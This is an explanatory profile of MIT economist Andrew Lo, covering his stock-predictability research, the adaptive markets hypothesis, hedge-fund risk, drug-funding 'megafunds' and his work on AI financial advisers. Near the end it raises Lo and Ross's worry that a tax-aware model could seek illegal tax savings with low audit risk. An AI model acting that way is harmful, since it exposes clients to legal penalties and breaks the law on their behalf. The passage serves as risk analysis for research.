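# Andrew W. Lo: career, ideas and work on AI in finance

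## Who is Andrew Lo, and how did Lo become a financial economist?

Andrew W. Lo is a financial economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Sloan School of Management. He holds the Charles E. and Susan T. Harris chair there, directs the Laboratory for Financial Engineering and is a principal investigator at the university's computer science laboratory. He also co-founded AlphaSimplex Group, an investment company, and several biotechnology firms. Economists know him mainly for statistical evidence, published in 1988, that US stock prices are partly predictable, and for the adaptive markets hypothesis, a later theory that treats markets as evolving populations.

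Lo's current projects include applying large language models (AI models trained on large amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary language) to financial advice, according to his MIT Sloan faculty page. In 2026, Lo and Jillian Ross, a research affiliate, reported that chatbots based their investment recommendations almost entirely on how much risk clients said they could tolerate and nearly ignored income, debts and time horizon, a pattern they called "heuristic collapse". Under US rules, human advisers are expected to base their advice on the client's whole situation, so the finding matters to regulators as well as engineers.

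Lo was named Financial Engineer of the Year in 2001 and made *Time* magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in 2012. He was elected a fellow of the American Finance Association in 2023 and received an MIT Sloan teaching award in May 2026. He has also held Sloan and Guggenheim fellowships.

### From Bronx Science to Merton's classroom

Lo described his education in *Andrew W. Lo*, a December 2011 interview for MIT's oral-history project, Infinite History. He was born in Hong Kong in 1960, came to New York by way of Taiwan at the age of five, and grew up in Queens, where his mother raised three children alone. He had mild dyslexia, which nobody recognised until much later, and could not memorise the multiplication table. Then the Bronx High School of Science, from which he graduated in 1977, adopted the "New Math", a curriculum built on sets, rings and fields. Lo calls it a disaster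 for most pupils, but it turned him from a C student into an A student.

A social studies course at the same school introduced him to economics through Robert Heilbroner's *The Worldly Philosophers*. He was also reading Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which mathematicians forecast the course of a civilisation. He suspects that economics attracted him because it was the real subject closest to theirs.

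Even so, he arrived at Yale meaning to study mathematics and biology. Sharon Oster, who taught intermediate microeconomics, changed his mind by combining intuition with rigorous models and making both relevant. Lo took every other course she taught, worked as her research assistant and wrote a senior thesis on game theory that he later published. His family was short of money, so he finished a year early, in 1980. Money also helped him choose between law school and a doctorate, since law school meant three years of tuition while a doctoral programme would pay him a stipend.

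Lo was disappointed with Harvard at first. The professor he had hoped to work with was on leave, and the first-semester courses covered much the same models he had learned at Yale. By the end of that semester he had filled out an application to law school. He dropped that plan in the spring, when he took an introductory finance course at MIT, which Harvard students could attend. It was taught by Robert Merton, one of the founders of modern option pricing theory and later a Nobel laureate. Lo had been studying general equilibrium theory, which concerns when a single set of prices can balance supply and demand in every market at once. He admired its mathematics but thought it had become too removed from anything observable. Merton's course applied equally demanding mathematics to problems that practitioners faced. Lo went on to take every finance course that MIT Sloan offered, and since Harvard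 had no examination field in finance, he petitioned it to create one.

In *Andrew W. Lo, PhD*, an October 2025 interview with the *Journal of Investment Consulting*, Lo still credited the same two teachers with turning him first to economics and then to finance.

Two other economists influenced the research more directly. Lo complained to Fischer Black, another pioneer of option pricing, that economists used the word "investment" for buying machines while finance professors used it for buying shares, and that nobody was reconciling the two. Black replied that contradictions delighted him because they meant there was work to be done, and Lo made this one the subject of his thesis. How a firm divides its funding for a machine between borrowing and issuing shares hardly matters in a market with no taxes or transaction costs, but there is a best mix when those costs exist. The thesis worked out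 the mathematics for a firm with projects continuing indefinitely. The second economist was Jerry Hausman, an MIT econometrician (a specialist in statistics for economic data) who became one of Lo's thesis advisers. As an exercise in Hausman's course, Lo sketched a new way to test whether stock prices are predictable.

He took the idea to the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, which hired him in 1984, when he was 24. About half of his first class walked out after he admitted his age and inexperience. His research went better. Wharton had hired nine assistant professors of finance that year, including Craig MacKinlay from the University of Chicago, and Lo and MacKinlay had lunch almost daily. Lo had a test, and MacKinlay suggested running it on real prices.

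### Two hypotheses that are easy to confuse

*A Nonrandom Walk Down Wall Street* (Lo, 1997), a later article for pension investors, shows why the question attracts so much effort. One dollar invested in US Treasury bills in January 1926 and continually reinvested would have grown to $14 by the end of 1996, compared with $1,370 in the stock market. An investor who knew at the start of each month which of the two would do better, and switched accordingly, would have turned that dollar into more than $2.3 billion. Nobody has such foresight, but even a very small part of it would be valuable. The search for it is one branch of financial engineering, which uses mathematics, statistics and computing to design investments and manage financial risk.

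According to the random walk hypothesis, past price changes do not help to predict future ones, just as five heads in a row do not alter the odds on the next toss of a fair coin. According to the efficient markets hypothesis, prices already reflect all the information available to investors, so any forecast based on that information comes too late to earn an unusual profit. Lo illustrates this second idea with an economist who tells a friend not to pick up a $100 bill from the pavement, because a real one would already be gone.

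Stephen LeRoy in 1973 and Robert Lucas in 1978 had already shown that prices in a perfectly efficient market need not follow a random walk, though academics in the 1960s had treated efficiency and the random walk as the same claim. Investors want a reward for bearing risk. If that reward rises in bad times and falls in good ones, returns will be somewhat predictable even though every price correctly reflects the available information.

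### The variance-ratio test

The test in Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, rests on a simple property of sums. Variance measures how widely returns scatter around their average. A two-week return is (in logarithms) the sum of two one-week returns, r₁ and r₂, and

Var(r₁ + r₂) = Var(r₁) + Var(r₂) + 2 Cov(r₁, r₂).

The last term, the covariance, measures how one week's return moves with the next. Under a random walk it is zero, so two-week returns have twice the variance of one-week returns. The variance ratio, which is the two-week variance divided by twice the one-week variance, should then be 1. The ratio is above 1 if good weeks tend to follow good weeks, and below 1 if prices tend to reverse. For two weeks, it is approximately 1 plus the autocorrelation, the correlation between one week's return and the next.

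A sample ratio will never be exactly 1, so the authors needed to know how large a gap chance alone could produce. One variance estimate comes from weekly returns and the other from returns over longer intervals. If the random walk holds, both estimate the same quantity, and the authors used a result of Hausman's to find the sampling error of the difference between them.

Lo and MacKinlay took 1,216 weeks of share prices from the New York and American stock exchanges, from September 1962 to December 1985, measuring each week from one Wednesday's close to the next. For an index that counts every company equally, the two-week variance ratio was 1.30. If weekly returns had a standard deviation of 2 per cent, and so a variance of 4, a random walk would give two-week returns a variance of 8, but a ratio of 1.30 would make it 10.4. The implied autocorrelation is about 30 per cent. This means that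 after a week in which the index beat its average by one percentage point, the best simple forecast for the following week is 0.3 points above average. That is a large effect for the stock market, though last week's return still accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variance in this week's (0.3 squared).

In the 1997 article, Lo extended the data to December 1992. The second index in the table weights companies by their market value, so large firms dominate it. The figures in brackets show the distance from 1 in standard errors, and values beyond 1.96 count as statistically significant.

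| Length of return | Equal-weighted index | Value-weighted index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.27 (5.29) | 1.06 (1.54) |
| 4 weeks | 1.58 (6.66) | 1.12 (1.64) |
| 8 weeks | 1.86 (7.15) | 1.15 (1.43) |
| 16 weeks | 1.94 (5.93) | 1.13 (0.86) |

The figures in the equal-weighted column decisively reject the random walk. Those in the value-weighted column all fall short of their cutoffs for significance, although the article marks them as significant too. So the predictability is mostly in small companies. The 1988 paper shows this directly by sorting shares into five groups by company size. Weekly autocorrelation was 42 per cent for the smallest fifth of companies and 14 per cent for the largest.

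### What critics said, and what the result means

The first objection came when the pair presented the paper at a conference. A senior economist assigned to comment on it refused to believe the numbers and told them they must have made a programming error. They had suspected this themselves, but when they reprogrammed the test, they got the same answer.

A more serious worry concerned shares that trade rarely. Suppose good news arrives on Monday. Large companies' shares trade at once and rise, but a small company's share may not trade until Tuesday, so its recorded price rises a day late. An index of both will then seem to rise two days running, although nobody could have traded at the stale price. Lo and MacKinlay modelled this effect by giving each share a fixed probability of trading on a given day. If 10 per cent of shares sit idle each day, the effect produces a weekly autocorrelation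 of only 2.1 per cent. If half of them do, which Lo and MacKinlay thought quite unrealistic, it reaches 17 per cent, still well short of 30. The reply is good but not conclusive, because the model treats idle days as independent of one another, and shares that stay idle for days at a stretch would produce a larger effect.

Changes in volatility between calm and wild years would not explain the result either. The variances of uncorrelated returns add up even when they change over time, so the expected ratio is still 1. Changing volatility does affect the margin of error, and the test allowed for that.

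Oddly, individual shares showed almost no pattern, with an average autocorrelation of minus 3 per cent across 625 companies. Since the index's past movements did help predict its later ones, this week's movement in some shares must carry information about next week's movement in others. The result also counted against a then-fashionable theory that prices overshoot and drift back, since that would push the ratios below 1.

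None of this proves that the market was inefficient. The 1988 paper says that, without a model of the returns investors require for bearing risk, rejecting the random walk "has few implications for the efficiency of market price formation". Lo also conceded in his 1997 article that trading costs may outweigh the gains from exploiting the pattern, which is strongest in small companies' shares, usually the most expensive to trade. He was bolder when he recalled the work in the 2025 interview, saying he had learned as a student that markets are efficient, "yet all the data we generated suggested the opposite". The paper is the better guide to what the test established, but the remark explains why he went on looking for another theory.

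### MIT, the laboratory and two books

Lo gave a talk at MIT in 1988, and the faculty offered him a post. He had earlier ties to Merton and Hausman there and accepted almost immediately. According to a 1994 MIT News report on his appointment to the new Harris & Harris chair, he had directed MIT Sloan's research programme in computational finance since September 1992 and its teaching track in financial engineering since July 1993.

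The Laboratory for Financial Engineering covers both subjects. MIT Sloan (2015) describes it as a partnership between academia and industry that also aims to help regulators and policymakers use financial technology. Students from across the university work on its projects from the first idea to publication. MIT's catalogue entry, *Laboratory for Financial Engineering*, lists five research areas: healthcare finance, financial behaviour and adaptive markets, asset-market dynamics, risk management, and financial technology and artificial intelligence. The 2015 brochure called the last area "Big Data and Financial Technology". In risk management, the laboratory tries to build early warnings of systemic risk, the risk that linked or similar behaviour by many participants disrupts a whole market or financial system.

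Lo brought together his statistical work from those years in two books. *The Econometrics of Financial Markets* (1997), written with MacKinlay and John Y. Campbell, is a textbook of methods for testing financial theories on data, and it won the Paul A. Samuelson Award that year. *A Non-Random Walk Down Wall Street* (1999) collects Lo and MacKinlay's articles on predictability. It includes their warning that when thousands of researchers search the same historical prices for patterns, some will find impressive ones by luck, a problem called "data snooping."

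By then Lo had come to think that asking whether a market is efficient was the wrong question. In 1997 he pointed out that engineers rate an engine as, say, 60 per cent efficient rather than test whether it is perfectly efficient. He thought markets could also be more or less efficient, and that a trader's profits could be a fair reward for a new technique, like a drug company's earnings from a new drug. The reward would not last long, because rivals copy financial techniques quickly.

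A result in the 1999 book fits this view. When Lo and MacKinlay repeated their test on prices from the decade after their original sample, it no longer rejected the random walk. Burton Malkiel, the Princeton economist whose *A Random Walk Down Wall Street* the book's title plays on, responded to critics of market efficiency in a chapter called *Potshots at the Efficient-Market Theory and Why They Miss*. He doubted that such patterns had ever been robust enough to trade on at a profit, and expected publication to eliminate any that were. Both sides therefore expected a known pattern to fade, but they disagreed about whether anyone had made money from it first, which is hard to determine from historical prices.

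## What did Lo do in industry, and how did it change the theory?

In 1999 Lo took a two-year leave from MIT and started AlphaSimplex Group with former students and consulting colleagues. For years he had taught that markets are efficient and that nobody should expect to beat them, which he said in 2025 had made him feel "like a total fraud". He did not believe the theory and knew very little about investing. He had written models of investment management and advised large institutions, but the institutions did the trading, and he had never invested for himself before he began teaching the subject.

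At AlphaSimplex, Lo watched large profits from trading strategies shrink as rival firms worked out what the company was doing and copied it. He has said in an interview that this experience led him to the adaptive markets hypothesis. That account is a little too simple, since he was already talking about degrees of efficiency in 1997, and in the same interview he also credits an earlier meeting. While Lo was still working towards tenure, a computer scientist who ran one of the first statistical-arbitrage funds (funds that trade many shares at once on small patterns in their prices) gave a talk at MIT. The visitor knew the equations in Lo and MacKinlay's 1988 paper and said that his first strategy had used them. He said it made money until everybody else copied it, and he then moved on to other strategies. His account is the closest thing to an answer to Malkiel's doubt that anyone ever profited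 from such patterns, though it is one unnamed manager's recollection, without figures.

While managing money, Lo was also surprised to find that losing other people's money hurt much more than losing his own. He told MIT Infinite History that he began teaching this in his investment classes. He also came to think that most people are too emotionally involved to manage their own savings well, much as surgeons are too involved to operate on relatives.

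### AlphaSimplex and its owners

Lo calls AlphaSimplex his hedge fund, but the firm also came to run mutual funds that ordinary investors could buy. Its flagship strategy follows trends by buying futures contracts in markets that have been rising and selling them in markets that have been falling. In December 2011 an MIT interviewer introduced him as the firm's founder and chief scientific officer, while an article he dated the same month describes him as its chairman and chief investment strategist.

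By 2022 Natixis Investment Managers, part of a French banking group, owned the firm. That October, Virtus Investment Partners (2022) announced that it would buy all of AlphaSimplex, which then managed $10.9 billion, for an undisclosed price. The announcement names the chief executive, chief investment officer and chief research strategist, but not Lo. Virtus Investment Partners (2023) reported that the sale closed on 1 April 2023 and put the assets under management at $8.3 billion.

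Lo no longer lists a post at AlphaSimplex, but the firm's *About Us* page still presents his adaptive markets hypothesis as the basis of its investment philosophy. So for much of the time Lo was developing the theory in print, he also had a business interest in its reputation.

### The hypothesis, premise by premise

In *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (2004), Lo tried to settle a dispute between defenders of efficient markets and behavioural economists. The behavioural economists had collected many cases of people behaving in ways the theory did not predict, such as fearing losses too much or overrating their own judgement. Lo thought these cases were important but did not amount to an alternative theory, and he likes to quote the saying that "it takes a model to beat a model".

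Lo's alternative has six premises. The first three are that individuals act in their own interest, make mistakes, and learn and adapt. An efficient-markets economist would accept the self-interest but give little weight to the mistakes or the learning, because in that theory competition corrects errors before they can affect prices. The other three premises concern the market as a whole. Competition drives people to adapt and to invent new ways of trading. Natural selection determines which traders remain, since those who lose enough money have to stop. The changing mix of traders then determines how prices behave.

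People learn through what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or settling for a choice that is good enough. Simon's critics asked how anyone could know that a choice was good enough without first working out the best one. Lo answers that people find out by trial and error. They keep a rule of thumb while it gives tolerable results and change it when it no longer does. If conditions change suddenly, they keep using the old rule for a while, and an observer may call them irrational when they are only badly adapted.

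*Adaptive Markets and the New World Order* (Lo, 2012) gives the fight-or-flight response as an example. The response raises blood pressure, speeds up reflexes and suppresses deliberation, which helps a person escape from a tiger. A falling share price can set off the same response and make an investor sell in a panic.

The article also explains why the efficient markets hypothesis seemed right for so long. From the mid-1930s to the mid-2000s, US markets were stable enough that an investor who bought a broad range of shares and held them for 10 to 20 years could expect similar returns and volatility almost regardless of the starting date. In late 2008, volatility rose above anything in the Great Depression. Lo concludes that the older theory "is not wrong; it is merely incomplete". In practice, he says, investors may at times earn less for holding riskier assets, and a clever strategy's unusual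 profits may become an ordinary return that anyone can buy.

The 2004 paper offered some evidence that market efficiency varies over time. Lo calculated the autocorrelation of monthly returns on the S&P index from 1871 to 2003 in successive five-year windows. The autocorrelation rose and fell, whereas it should have shrunk towards zero if markets had become steadily more efficient. On this measure, the market was more efficient in the 1950s than in the early 1990s. The evidence is fairly weak, because a correlation based on 60 months has a standard error of about 0.13 (1/√60) and so would vary a good deal by chance.

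### Why odd behaviour might survive

Lo later worked out the mathematics with Thomas Brennan in *The Origin of Behavior* (2011), which models how selection acts on inherited behaviour. He says he finally understood how the two camps fitted together when they wrote it.

Suppose that animals nest either in a valley or on high ground. Three seasons in four are sunny, and then only the valley nests survive. In the remaining wet seasons, only the nests on high ground survive. Each surviving parent leaves three offspring. The best choice for any single animal is always the valley, but a population that always chooses the valley dies out in the first wet season. If a fraction f of the animals nests in the valley, the population multiplies by 3f in a sunny season and by 3(1 − f) in a wet one. Its long-run growth rate is therefore

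0.75 ln(3f) + 0.25 ln(3(1 − f)),

which is highest when f = 0.75. The population then grows by about 71 per cent per generation, compared with 50 per cent if it splits evenly. Over time, animals that choose at random in proportion to the odds crowd out those that always make the individually sensible choice. Psychologists see people do the same thing in guessing games, where it costs them points, and usually class it as a mistake.

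The result depends on all the animals facing the same weather. If each nest had its own independent weather, a population that always chose the valley would grow by 125 per cent per generation, and selection would favour the choice that economists call rational. The same model can therefore produce both kinds of behaviour. But it describes inherited habits, and traders can change strategy in an afternoon, so applying it to markets requires some trust in the analogy.

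Lo presented the whole theory to general readers in *Adaptive Markets* (2017) and deliberately left out most of the mathematics. *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (2024), a technical book he wrote with Ruixun Zhang, includes that mathematics for academic economists.

### How a strategy wears out

An invented example shows the cycle. Suppose hasty sellers keep pushing some share prices too low, and buying those shares and waiting would earn $50 million a year in total. Running a fund that does this costs $5 million a year. The first fund to find the pattern makes $45 million in profit. Rivals notice, and once five funds share the money, each makes $5 million in profit. With ten funds, they only cover their costs. If two more join before anyone realises, each fund takes in about $4.2 million, all of them lose money, and the weakest leave. Later a panic brings in more hasty sellers, and the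 strategy becomes profitable again for the funds still using it.

Malkiel also expected known patterns to fade, so the disagreement is over how long that takes and whether it lasts.

In an article called *Where Do Alphas Come From?* (2008), Lo proposed a way to measure how much of a fund's return comes from prediction. Let w be the share of the portfolio held in an asset and R the asset's return. The expected return from that holding is

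E[wR] = Cov(w, R) + E[w]E[R].

The covariance is positive if the manager tends to hold more of the asset just before it rises. The other term is what the manager would earn from the average holding without foresight. If a share rises 10 per cent in half of all months and falls 10 per cent in the rest, holding it all the time earns nothing on average. A manager who holds it only in the rising months, and cash otherwise, earns an average of 5 per cent a month, all of it from the covariance. As imitators learn to make the same forecast, they buy earlier and the covariance shrinks. The measure applies equally to Warren Buffett, who forecasts over years, and to a day trader who forecasts over minutes.

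### Could any evidence refute it?

Advisor Perspectives' review *What We Can Learn from Andrew Lo's Adaptive Markets* (2017) admires the book's insights but argues that Lo's theory is not really a hypothesis. By the philosopher Karl Popper's standard, a hypothesis must risk being proved wrong, as a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. The review objects that a theory allowing markets to be efficient at some times and inefficient at others may be compatible with anything.

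Lo answered a similar question in 2025 by comparing the theory to ecology. He thinks markets should be studied the way an ecologist studies a forest. To find out whether the forest is sustainable, the ecologist first spends months in the field cataloguing species and who eats whom, rather than starting by testing one equation. The ecologist then builds a model, and only after that says which losses would make the ecosystem collapse.

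This is a reasonable account of how to do the research, but it answers only half of the objection. The ecologist ends up with a prediction that can fail. The adaptive markets hypothesis can also produce such predictions in particular cases, for example that a strategy's returns will fall as more funds use it. But if the returns did not fall, defenders of the hypothesis could always say that conditions had changed. The efficient markets hypothesis has a related weakness, because its defenders can explain any predictable return as a reward for risk.

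Lo admits that the theory has much less empirical support than its rival and that practitioners know it better than academics do. He partly blames himself, because he first published it in a journal for practitioners, gave the first complete account in a trade book, and never framed it as a simple alternative that other researchers could test against standard models.

### Crowded trades and August 2007

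Funds that have copied one another may all need to sell the same assets at the same time. In *Systemic Risk and Hedge Funds*, presented at an economics conference in October 2004, Lo, Nicholas Chan, Mila Getmansky and Shane Haas warned that systemic risk was rising. Banks lent to hedge funds and ran trading desks that resembled them, so losses at the funds could spread to the banks.

The authors could not see what the funds owned, so they looked for evidence in the monthly returns the funds reported. A fund whose assets rarely trade has to estimate their value, and its estimates tend to lag behind the market, so one good month tends to follow another. Autocorrelation, the statistic at the centre of the random walk work, therefore became a rough measure of how hard a fund's assets would be to sell quickly.

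In the second week of August 2007, several well-known quantitative funds suffered very large losses, while the stock market ended the week slightly higher. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), Lo and Amir Khandani, a doctoral student at MIT, investigated the losses by simulating a simple strategy that buys the previous day's worst-performing shares and bets against the best. The strategy's average return before trading costs fell from 1.38 per cent a day in 1995 to 0.13 per cent in 2007. Competition probably explains much of that decline, but US exchanges also cut the smallest price step to one cent in 2001, which would have removed some profits that existed only on paper.

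Funds could make up for thinner profits by borrowing more. Khandani and Lo considered a fund with $8 of positions, counting both purchases and bets on falling prices, for every dollar of its own capital:

| Day | Simulated return |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 August | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 August | +23.7% |

A fund that kept its positions through all four days would have lost about 7 per cent, while one that sold them on Thursday evening would have lost a quarter of its capital.

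Khandani and Lo hypothesized that a large fund or a bank's trading desk had sold its portfolio in a hurry, possibly to raise cash after losses in an unrelated market. The sale moved prices against everyone with similar positions, and risk limits then forced some of them to sell too. The rebound on Friday supports this explanation, because real bad news about so many companies would hardly have reversed in a day. However, Khandani and Lo had no records of who sold.

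Lo later described the general danger in terms of crowds. A crowd can be wise when its members judge independently, but when they all think alike, they rush to sell the same investments at the same time. He has since raised this worry about trading by language models.

In November 2008, two months after Lehman Brothers failed, Lo testified about hedge funds to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. He asked Congress to make large funds report their assets and borrowing to regulators in confidence. He also proposed a permanent body to investigate financial failures, modeled on the board that investigates plane crashes. Lo had founded a firm that such rules might cover, so he was asking for more oversight of his own industry. US regulators began collecting confidential data from private-fund advisers in 2012, but the US has no permanent investigative body like the one he proposed.

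### The megafund

Lo became interested in medicine after five people close to him died of cancer over six years and he felt useless. He had assumed that a treatment would get funding whenever patients needed it and the science looked promising. He learned that a drug can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to develop and test, usually fails, and may earn nothing for over a decade.

In *Commercializing Biomedical Research Through Securitization Techniques* (2012), Lo, Jose-Maria Fernandez and Roger Stein proposed a "megafund" that would finance many drug projects at once. Their example starts with a single project that costs $200 million, takes ten years and has a 5 per cent chance of success. A success would be worth $12.3 billion, so the average payoff is $615 million. That is an attractive return of about 12 per cent a year, but the investor has a 95 per cent chance of losing everything.

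Suppose a fund puts $30 billion into 150 such projects, and each succeeds or fails independently. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95^150, or about 0.05 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is 99.95 per cent. The chance of at least two is 99.6 per cent. Two successes would bring in $24.6 billion, so lenders owed that much in the tenth year could be almost sure of getting it.

The plan therefore relies on securitisation. The fund pools the projects and sells bonds, which it repays from the proceeds before shareholders receive anything. Lo prefers bonds to shares for several reasons. Bond markets are, by his estimate, ten to a hundred times larger than stock markets. Biotechnology investors typically expect returns of 20 to 35 per cent a year or more, while sound companies can borrow at single-digit rates. Borrowing also lets founders keep more of the company, since a founder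 who takes a drug all the way to approval often ends up owning less than 5 per cent.

The weak point is the assumption that the projects succeed or fail independently. Suppose that all 150 rely on the same theory of a disease, and that the theory has an even chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, every drug fails. If it is right, each drug has a 10 per cent chance of success. Each project still has a 5 per cent chance, but the chance of at least one success drops from 99.95 per cent to about 50 per cent. Spreading the projects evenly over ten unrelated theories raises it to 99.4 per cent, though total failure is still about 14 times as likely as it would be if all the projects were independent. A megafund therefore needs many different scientific ideas, and adding more drugs is a poor substitute.

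Lo said in 2025 that investors had successfully adopted half of the plan by spreading money over many projects. Nobody has yet done the other half, financing the projects with securitised debt, and he calls this his greatest disappointment. He thinks bond investors lack accepted tools for estimating the risk, and points out that the market for mortgage securities grew rapidly once traders had a formula for theirs. That formula, the Gaussian copula, was best known for estimating how likely loans are to default together. It is an awkward precedent because *Wired* blamed it for the 2008 crisis, as an endnote to the interview mentions. Lo expects securitised drug funding within a few years, but concedes that he has "been feeling that way for the past five years".

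### The companies and the disclosed interests

Lo first tried to supply the missing tools by publishing statistical forecasts of which drugs regulators would approve. He says the drug industry responded with silence and indifference, so he and Shomesh Chaudhuri, a former doctoral student, founded QLS Technologies to sell such forecasts to drug companies and investors. A sister company, QLS Advisors, applies data science and AI to portfolios of biomedical projects, according to Stern Strategy Group, a speakers' agency. Lo also co-founded BridgeBio Pharma, which develops treatments for genetic diseases.

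MIT's *Other Affiliations and Conflict Disclosure*, last updated on 13 June 2026, lists Lo as a co-founder of these companies and of ENRAPT, Quantile Health, Rutherford Energy Ventures, TechTransferase and Uncommon Cures. He chairs ENRAPT and QLS Advisors and is a director of BridgeBio, TechTransferase and Uncommon Cures. The page also lists 20 organisations he advises and 25 personal investments, mostly in biotechnology.

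He has also received pay in the past six years from AlphaSimplex, the investment bank Lazard and the exchange operator CME, among others. J.P. Morgan's asset and wealth management business has helped to fund his MIT laboratory. That business sells financial advice, so its funding is relevant to judging the laboratory's research on AI advisers.

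## How did Lo come to write on AI in finance?

Lo's work on AI goes back to 1994, when he and two colleagues trained neural networks to price options. Neural networks are programs that adjust their internal numbers to fit examples. Fischer Black and Robert Merton, who had both influenced Lo when he was a student, specialised in options.

### Teaching a network to price options

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed "strike" price on a set date. The formula that Black published with Myron Scholes in 1973 values it at

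C = S·Φ(d₁) − X·e^(−rτ)·Φ(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/X) + (r + σ²/2)τ] / (σ√τ) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√τ.

S is the share price, X the strike price, τ the time left, r the interest rate and σ the share's volatility. Φ(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. The formula assumes that volatility never changes and that prices move without jumps, so it is inaccurate when volatility shifts or prices jump.

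Hutchinson, Lo and Poggio (1994), in *A Nonparametric Approach to Pricing and Hedging Derivative Securities via Learning Networks*, asked whether a network could learn the Black–Scholes formula from examples alone. They simulated two years of daily prices for a $50 share and used the formula to price about 80 options on it, which gave them roughly 6,000 examples. The network received only two inputs, the time left until the option expired and the share price divided by the strike price. It did not need the interest rate or the volatility, because neither changed during the simulation. Training adjusted about 20 numbers in the network until its prices were as close as possible to the Black–Scholes prices.

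The authors tried several kinds of network on fresh simulated data, and later on actual prices of options on S&P 500 futures from 1987 to 1991. The table shows the average share of the variation in option prices that each method explained in data not used to fit it.

| Method | Simulated options | S&P 500 futures options |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear regression | 83.4% | 75.6% |
| Radial basis function network | 99.95% | 93.3% |
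| Multilayer perceptron | 99.5% | 95.5% |
| Black–Scholes formula | 100% | 84.8% |

A trader who has sold an option also needs to know how many shares to hold against it. If the option gains 60 cents when the share gains a dollar, holding 0.6 of a share cancels the risk until the ratio changes and the trader has to adjust. The authors made this adjustment once a day along 500 new simulated price paths. For a three-month option worth $2.29, the radial basis network left a smaller error than Black–Scholes on about 36 per cent of the paths. The network could do better on some paths, even though Black–Scholes had generated the prices, because the formula assumes continuous adjustment and daily adjustment leaves some error even with the right formula. Over all the paths the formula was better, with a typical error of about 21 cents against 30 for the network.

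The hedging results on actual options were mixed. From July 1988 to December 1991, after the effects of the 1987 crash had passed, the multilayer perceptron made smaller errors on options with more than about two months left, and Black–Scholes made smaller ones on the rest. The formula was also a fairly weak benchmark. The authors estimated its volatility from the previous 60 days, and they acknowledged that practitioners seldom used it in its original form. They recommended networks for cases where no good formula exists, and warned against trusting a network on inputs unlike its training data, where they had found its worst hedging error.

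### Credit cards and runaway trading programs

In 2010 Lo applied machine learning to household debt. *Consumer Credit Risk Models via Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Khandani, Kim and Lo, 2010) uses a large bank's transaction records combined with credit-bureau files from January 2005 to April 2009. The bank removed names and other identifying details, and the researchers ran every calculation on computers in its offices.

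Ordinary credit scores ranked customers well, but they adjusted slowly. In 2007 and 2008, customers with a given score defaulted more often than customers with the same score had before. Bank transactions gave earlier signs of trouble. In any six months, 5.3 per cent of customers fell at least 90 days behind on their payments, compared with 10.8 per cent of those whose direct deposits had recently dropped sharply. The model combined many such signals. Between May 2008 and April 2009, its average risk score was 61.9 for customers who went on to fall 90 days behind and 2.1 for all customers.

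The authors estimated that a bank could save 6 to 25 per cent of its total losses by cutting credit lines based on these forecasts, after subtracting the revenue lost on customers it cut by mistake. When they added the individual forecasts together, the totals explained 85 per cent of the variation in actual delinquency rates. This suggested that the forecasts could give early warning of systemic risk, although data on one bank's customers in one credit cycle are weak evidence for that.

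Lo became a principal investigator at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 2011. Two years later, he and Andrei Kirilenko, who had been chief economist of the US futures market regulator until 2012, published *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law*, a paper about how financial software fails (Kirilenko and Lo, 2013). It added a corollary to the old saying that whatever can go wrong will: it goes wrong "faster and bigger when computers are involved".

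Their best example is Knight Capital, a large US broker-dealer. On 1 August 2012, newly installed software sent a flood of mistaken orders to the New York Stock Exchange in the first half-hour of trading. Closing the resulting positions cost $457.6 million, which effectively wiped out the firm's capital. A rival bought the firm that December.

Better testing would have helped Knight, but Kirilenko and Lo thought it could not protect the whole market, because programs that each work properly on their own can still disrupt it when they interact. Lo had seen something similar in August 2007. Kirilenko and Lo wanted regulators to treat automated markets as engineered systems, with safeguards at several levels and automatic audits of the code, and to write rules that favoured no particular technology. Lo returned to the theme in *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the financial system* (2016). By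 then the new products under discussion included robo-advisers, which build and adjust clients' portfolios automatically.

### The turn to language models

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Lo asked it what he should do if he lost more than 25 per cent of his life savings in the stock market. Vereckey reports in *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?* that the reply was reasonable and neutral in tone, but that one of its suggestions would have been wrong for most investors. Lo concluded that generative AI was not yet fully trustworthy for investment advice.

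In March 2024, Lo and Ross (2024) proposed a research agenda to address this doubt in *Generative AI from Theory to Practice*. They chose financial advice as a test case because mistakes are costly and the law already sets standards for advisers, and they expected the lessons to apply to medicine and law as well. They set out four requirements and treated the first two as a single challenge.

The first requirement is expertise. When they asked ChatGPT to explain with references why prices might return to an average, it cited a real paper but gave the wrong authors and the wrong year. General financial knowledge was less of a problem. Lo said at an MIT conference later in 2024 that ChatGPT came "remarkably close" to passing on the knowledge expected of human advisers, and that it passed with a fairly small module of financial material, as Vereckey reported in *Can generative AI provide trusted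 financial advice?*

Advice also has to suit the client in both content and tone. Lo's rule is to match a calm client's tone and take the opposite tone with one who is panicking or euphoric, since extreme moods lead to bad trades.

Trustworthiness is harder to achieve. Lo and Ross called a language model "inherently sociopathic" because it imitates feeling without any deep model of other people's emotions. It can therefore give good and bad advice in the same pleasant, convincing way. They doubted that larger models would fix this and suggested building in specialised structures for empathy, like the brain's specialised regions. They also wanted to use the mathematics behind the adaptive markets hypothesis to select among models, so that versions that advised well would survive, much as successful trainees stay in the profession.

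A later test cast some doubt on the need for special structures. Lo repeated his question about lost savings with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The model expressed sympathy before giving advice, and Lo said the results "blew me away". It was a general-purpose model that had learned the right manner without any module of Lo's. Lo and Ross could answer that this is still imitation, and that further statistical training may remove the behavior.

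The last requirement is regulatory compliance, which includes explaining a recommendation both to a retiree who never finished high school and to a professional regulator. Lo and Ross saw a danger in their own approach. A model that knows the tax code can legally reduce a client's tax bill, but it could also look for illegal savings with less than a 1 per cent chance of triggering an audit.

### An adviser bound to the client

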